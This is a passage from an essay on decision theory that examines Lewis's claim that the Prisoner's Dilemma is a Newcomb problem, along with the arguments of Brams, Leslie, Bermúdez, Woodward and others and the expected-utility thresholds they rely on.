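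Experiments give a rough idea of what r might be. In the dictionary entry, Rapoport described studies in which people played repeatedly against a programmed player that always cooperated. About half the people cooperated fully in return, and about half exploited it throughout. If people behaved the same way in a single game, r would be close to a half, where the estimate matters most.

Collective rationality needs no probability estimate if it is only a standard for judging what two players do together, but to advise one prisoner who might be exploited, it needs an estimate much like the one Brams's argument needs. So Rapoport's objection doesn't favour his own approach over Brams's.

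### How good an estimate Brams needs

Brams's best reply is that a prisoner doesn't have to know p exactly. He can average the values he thinks possible, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, and cooperate if the result is above the threshold. With payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, the threshold is 101 / 200, or 0.505, so anyone who puts p somewhere between 0.6 and 0.95 should cooperate. He would also lose little by somewhat overestimating p. If p is really 0.5, cooperating is worth 50 and defecting 51, whereas if p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 90 and defecting 11.

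A rough estimate of p is less useful when the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If a prisoner thinks every value of p from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.75, which is exactly the threshold, so the prisoner has no reason to prefer either act.

Real players also tend to know more than the isolated prisoner does. Two burglars who have worked together know something of how the other thinks, and states in an arms race may have watched each other for decades. But if a pair have always cooperated, they have seen only how well each foresees cooperation, not betrayal. Suppose the leader is certain that the follower will foresee his cooperation. With payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, he should cooperate if he thinks the chance that the follower would also foresee his defection is above one in a hundred. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that chance has to be above a half.

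## Lewis's claim that the two problems are one, and the objections to it

Four years after Brams's article, David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. His first footnote cites Nozick, Brams, Lawrence Davis and Howard Sobel for noticing that the problems are related, but doesn't mention Rapoport. Lewis's version doesn't require anyone to predict anything, whereas Brams had needed one prisoner to predict the other's choice and act on the prediction.

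### From the predictor to the other prisoner

Lewis first retells the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's sums. Each of two prisoners, in separate rooms, can take a transparent box containing $1,000. Lewis calls this "ratting", partly because he considers it rational. A prisoner who leaves the box gets no reward for it, but his partner receives $1,000,000. The possible results are the same as in Brams's symmetrical table, but Lewis's version makes clear that each prisoner controls his own thousand and his partner's million.

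Your decision then has three features:

1. You can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. You may also get $1,000,000, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it.
3. You get the million if and only if your partner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the first two features, but its third is that you get the million if and only if the predictor expects you to leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference by dropping details of Newcomb's story that he thinks are irrelevant to your choice.

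One such detail is timing. Making the prediction in advance is a good way to ensure that your choice can't affect it, but a prediction made during or after your choice would also do if it were equally unaffected. No one has to form a belief about you, either. A computer could run some process and trigger a machine that puts the million in the box. The million only has to depend on a "potentially predictive process", one whose result would justify predicting that you will leave the thousand.

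One such process is simulation, in which someone makes a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus that matches the way you decide. Its choice is evidence of yours even if nobody uses it to predict anything. In this version of the problem, you get the million if and only if your replica leaves its thousand. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as your fellow prisoner. Putting him in the replica's place restores the third feature of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

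Each replacement swaps a general condition for a special case, so the argument makes the Prisoner's Dilemma one kind of Newcomb problem without making every Newcomb problem a Prisoner's Dilemma. The last replacement is the most doubtful, because a stranger may be a very poor replica of you. Lewis accepts this but argues that a poor replica can be good enough.

### How good a replica the partner has to be

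Lewis measures the quality of a replica by its average estimated reliability. This is the average of the chooser's two conditional degrees of belief that the process will predict correctly, one given that he takes his thousand and the other given that he leaves it. Lewis defines r as the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, which is 0.001 if value is proportional to money.

The threshold follows in a few lines. Let a be your probability that your partner leaves his thousand given that you leave yours, and b your probability that he takes his given that you take yours. Counting the million as 1, the conditional expected utilities are:

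- Leave the thousand: a
- Take the thousand: r + (1 − b)

Leaving it is better if a + b is greater than 1 + r. The average of a and b must therefore be above (1 + r) / 2, which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money.

Ferejohn's table gave the same figure, but with a single probability of correct prediction for both acts. Lewis uses two, so he can handle a partner who always cooperates or always defects. The two probabilities then average a half, so you have no reason to cooperate. Lewis's measure also sorts Levi's three records correctly, because the average reliability is 0.9 in the second record and about 0.5004 in the other two, which is slightly too low.

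The formula also works for the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Defecting adds 1 to your payoff whatever your partner does, and his cooperation adds 2 whatever you do. So r is a half and the threshold is three-quarters, as it was for Brams's leader.

Not every Prisoner's Dilemma fits Lewis's form exactly, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any two-player dilemma can take this form, which is true of the ranking of the payoffs but not always of their sizes. If the temptation is 10 instead of 4, defecting gains you 7 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so no single sum can correspond to the thousand in Newcomb's problem. The average of a and b then no longer determines which choice has the higher expected payoff. With a at 1 and b at 0.8, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 3.6. With a at 0.8 and b at 1, the average is still 0.9, but cooperating is worth 2.6 and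 defecting 2.

Lewis's definition partly answers Rapoport's worry about probabilities that are hard to evaluate. It uses only the prisoner's own estimate, so he doesn't need a record of earlier games. With Newcomb's sums, it is enough to think your partner is 51 per cent likely to cooperate if you do and 49 per cent likely to cooperate if you don't. But the definition doesn't help a prisoner who has no settled opinion about his partner.

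Evidence about real people who resemble each other has limited use here. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions experiments in which twins cooperated more often than strangers, but it doesn't suggest that the twins reasoned from their likeness. A high rate of cooperation doesn't by itself make one twin's choice a good guide to the other's, because a and b depend on how often the twins' choices match when one cooperates and when one defects.

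Lewis grants that some prisoners will be below the threshold, because they are too different from each other, because both tend to choose at random, or because r is high. Conditional expected utility and dominance then both recommend defecting, so there is no disagreement about what is rational. He would still allow someone to call this a Newcomb problem, because it has the first two features and the million still depends on a potentially predictive process.

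### One problem, two opposite answers

Brams thought the likeness between the problems gave prisoners a reason to cooperate. Lewis accepts the likeness but would still defect. He would take the thousand however reliable the predictive process was, and he would rat on his partner however sure he was that they would decide alike, because in both cases taking the thousand would not affect whether he got the million.

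The identity therefore limits which opinions you can combine. If you would one-box against a predictor with a given reliability, you should cooperate with a partner whom you think equally reliable as a replica, provided the stakes are in the same proportion. If you would two-box, you should defect. The identity doesn't settle the dispute over which pair of opinions is right. Lewis uses the estimate only to say when the two principles conflict. His own advice doesn't depend on it, so Rapoport's objection doesn't affect that advice.

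He also used the identity to answer people who distrust intuitions about a case as strange as Newcomb's. He wrote that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so nobody can dismiss the question as a fantasy.

John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), used Lewis's idea of replicas but reached the opposite conclusion. He imagines a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he meets a double who mirrors his every movement. When Leslie throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie doesn't cause the second throw, but he can ensure it, because if he threw, his double would too. He calls this "quasi-causing" the throw, and argues that it is as good as causing it if he wants a second bird killed.

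Leslie then replaces the double with a computer model that appears on a screen. You and the model each have two buttons, CONFESS and DON'T. If you both press CONFESS, you get a thousand minutes of freedom, and if you both press DON'T, you get a million. Pressing CONFESS always adds a thousand minutes, whatever the model does. But the model has copied you every time you stuck out your tongue or waved your arms. Leslie thinks it would be absurd to press CONFESS after seeing this.

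To explain what is wrong with dominance here, Leslie replaces the model with an actor who watches you and tries to imitate you. The four payoffs are the same, and CONFESS still comes out ahead whatever the actor does. Yet it is plainly the wrong button, because pressing it will probably make the actor press it too. Lewis can agree about the actor, since your choice then affects whether you get the million, and the second of Lewis's three conditions fails. Leslie has to show that quasi-causing should be treated like causing. He argues mainly that most people, facing the screen, would treat them alike.

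Leslie extends the argument from exact replicas to ordinary people by comparing two computers. Each fails to match you 8 per cent of the time, one because its electricity supply is irregular and the other because its model of you is crude. He sees no reason to choose differently in the two cases, and he regards another person as just a cruder model. If confessing alone brought only one minute on top of the million, the threshold under Lewis's formula would be 0.5000005, and Leslie thinks almost any likeness between prisoners would be enough.

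Leslie holds that you quasi-cause only behaviour that has similar causes to your own, and never the causes themselves, even though your behaviour is evidence of them. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, your decision not to smoke can't quasi-cause your twin to lack the gene. This lets Leslie one-box while agreeing with Nozick that the man in the inherited disease case shouldn't choose baseball to live longer.

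Leslie's restriction is hard to justify in his own symmetrical universe. Your double would act differently only if the earlier conditions that produced both your actions had been different. If your throwing a stone ensures that your double throws one, it seems to ensure those earlier conditions too. The restriction also makes Leslie's advice depend on how the predictor works. If a predictor filled the opaque box after testing you for a gene that makes people one-box, your choice would be evidence only of the gene and its effects on the test, and Leslie's rule would seem to favour taking both boxes. A one-boxer who follows conditional expected utility would treat this predictor like any other with the same reliability.

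### Which dilemmas are Newcomb problems

Sobel argued in 1985 that some Prisoner's Dilemmas, but not all, are Newcomb problems. He limited his discussion to "near-certainty" problems, a much stricter class than Lewis's, whose threshold is barely above a half. Emil Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, classifies this as an objection based on an asymmetry in the players' beliefs, and argues that it doesn't defeat Lewis's thesis.

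How far Sobel and Lewis disagree depends on what counts as a Newcomb problem. Two strangers who regard their choices as unrelated can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both principles give each of them good reason to defect. The strangers are in a Newcomb problem if it only has to have the structure Lewis describes, but not if it has to set the two principles against each other, as Lewis concedes in his footnote about cases below the threshold. This narrower meaning fits his opening claim better, because he says there that the problems are the same "considered as puzzles about rationality".

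José Luis Bermúdez made a more sweeping objection in 2013. He argued that a player with the beliefs that make Newcomb's problem puzzling can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomb's player is tempted to one-box because he is confident that the prediction will match his choice. For the two problems to be the same, a prisoner must be just as confident that his partner will choose as he does. But then he no longer takes seriously the outcomes in which one prisoner exploits the other, and Bermúdez argued that a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma requires those outcomes.

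Lewis's low threshold provides one answer. Suppose the partner is a replica with a reliability of only 0.6 after either choice. If you cooperate, you then have a 0.4 chance of being exploited, so all four outcomes are real possibilities. Yet leaving the thousand has a conditional expected utility of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking it, and the principles still conflict. Bermúdez could reply that a formal conflict isn't enough to give the problem its force. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6. Leslie quotes this and says that it is "definitely untrue" of himself.

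A Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what the players would get from each combination of choices, so even very high confidence that your partner will match you doesn't remove the unlikely outcomes from the payoff table. Only certainty rules out the outcomes in which the players choose differently. In Newcomb's problem, an infallible predictor likewise rules out the empty box for a one-boxer and the $1,001,000 for a two-boxer. So the two problems still change together, as Lewis would expect.

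Esteban Céspedes also defended Lewis, calling Bermúdez's argument unsound in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013). Mark Thomas Walker objected that Bermúdez assumes the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez replied in 2015 by distinguishing two kinds of choice. In a parametric choice, you decide against a fixed background, as when you choose whether to carry an umbrella. In a strategic choice, the result also depends on someone else's decision. Bermúdez held that Newcomb's player faces a parametric choice and a prisoner a strategic one. In a rejoinder the same year, listed on PhilArchive, Walker denied that this distinction could refute Lewis. Badici agrees with Walker, arguing that Newcomb's problem has enough of the features of a game that two of them side by side count as a strategic game.

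The distinction matters less to the choice than it appears to. Someone who follows dominance doesn't need to know how his partner reasons, and someone who maximises conditional expected utility needs to know only how likely the partner is to match each act. He can use any facts about the partner's reasoning to estimate this. But if he expects the partner to work out that defecting is dominant and to defect regardless, the average reliability falls to a half. Some dilemmas therefore fall below Lewis's threshold, though others may still be above it.

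### The predictor's motives and repeated play

P. A. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, points out that the predictor's interests differ from a prisoner's. Each prisoner wants the best outcome for himself and can benefit the other by cooperating. It isn't clear what would benefit the predictor. As far as Woodward can tell, the predictor would rather the player got something than nothing, but doesn't want the player to get all the money.

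This is a serious difference for Brams, whose follower has to act on a prediction against his own interest. It matters less to Lewis, who allows a machine with no interests to fill the box. Each of Lewis's prisoners is the player in one Newcomb problem and the replica in the other, and his interests matter only in the problem where he is the player. The predictor's motives do matter for the converse claim, that a Newcomb problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel argues that some Newcomb problems, though not all, are Prisoner's Dilemmas between player and predictor. This can happen if both would rather have one-boxing correctly predicted than two-boxing correctly predicted, although the latter is the equilibrium.

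Woodward's other objection is to Lewis's remark about real life. The usual examples of the dilemma are nations deciding whether to raise trade barriers, legislators deciding whether to support each other's bills, and rival firms setting prices, all of whom deal with the same partners repeatedly. Woodward argues that in a repeated Newcomb problem, a player does better by leaving the thousand every time than by taking it every time, even if the predictor is only a little better than chance. He concludes that we shouldn't be quick to follow dominance in these common, repeated dilemmas.

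Whether a causal reasoner should agree depends on how the predictions are linked to earlier choices. If the predictor fills a hundred opaque boxes before the first round and never changes them, taking the thousand in every round adds $100,000 to whatever the boxes hold. But if he bases each prediction on what you did in earlier rounds, leaving the thousand in this round can put a million in the next round's box, which is an ordinary causal reason to leave it. Lewis's conditions require only that you can't affect the million at stake in the current round, so Lewis could cooperate in such a series without giving up his view of the single case.

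Woodward is therefore right that many everyday dilemmas differ from the one Lewis analysed, but this doesn't undermine the identity between the one-shot problems. Some everyday dilemmas are closer to Lewis's, such as Leslie's example of voting in an election that your party seems sure to win. If all its supporters reasoned that one vote makes no difference, the party would lose. Other supporters can't reward or punish a vote they know nothing about, so repeating the election gives you little extra reason to turn out. Leslie thinks that your voting quasi-causes people like you to vote, though he admits that some of them will vote for the other party.

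Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He accepts Lewis's model and applies results from game theory to it, concluding that the player should take both boxes in a single play and one box if the problem repeats indefinitely. Nozick's story leaves it unclear which case the player faces, because the player has seen the predictor succeed many times before. One-boxers and two-boxers may therefore each be giving the right answer to a different problem.

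This may well explain some people's intuitions, but it can't remove the disagreement, since philosophers still give both answers when it is clear that the choice will never recur. Schmidt-Petri also argues that the predictor needs no special powers to succeed, because the symmetry of the game leads both players to act alike. In a single play, the player takes both boxes and the predictor expects him to. A predictor could build a perfect record this way without ever meeting a one-boxer. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the player has chosen twenty thousand times, often as randomly as he could, and has found the million every time he took one box and never when he took both. One-boxers base their argument on that kind of record, and the symmetry of the payoffs doesn't explain it.
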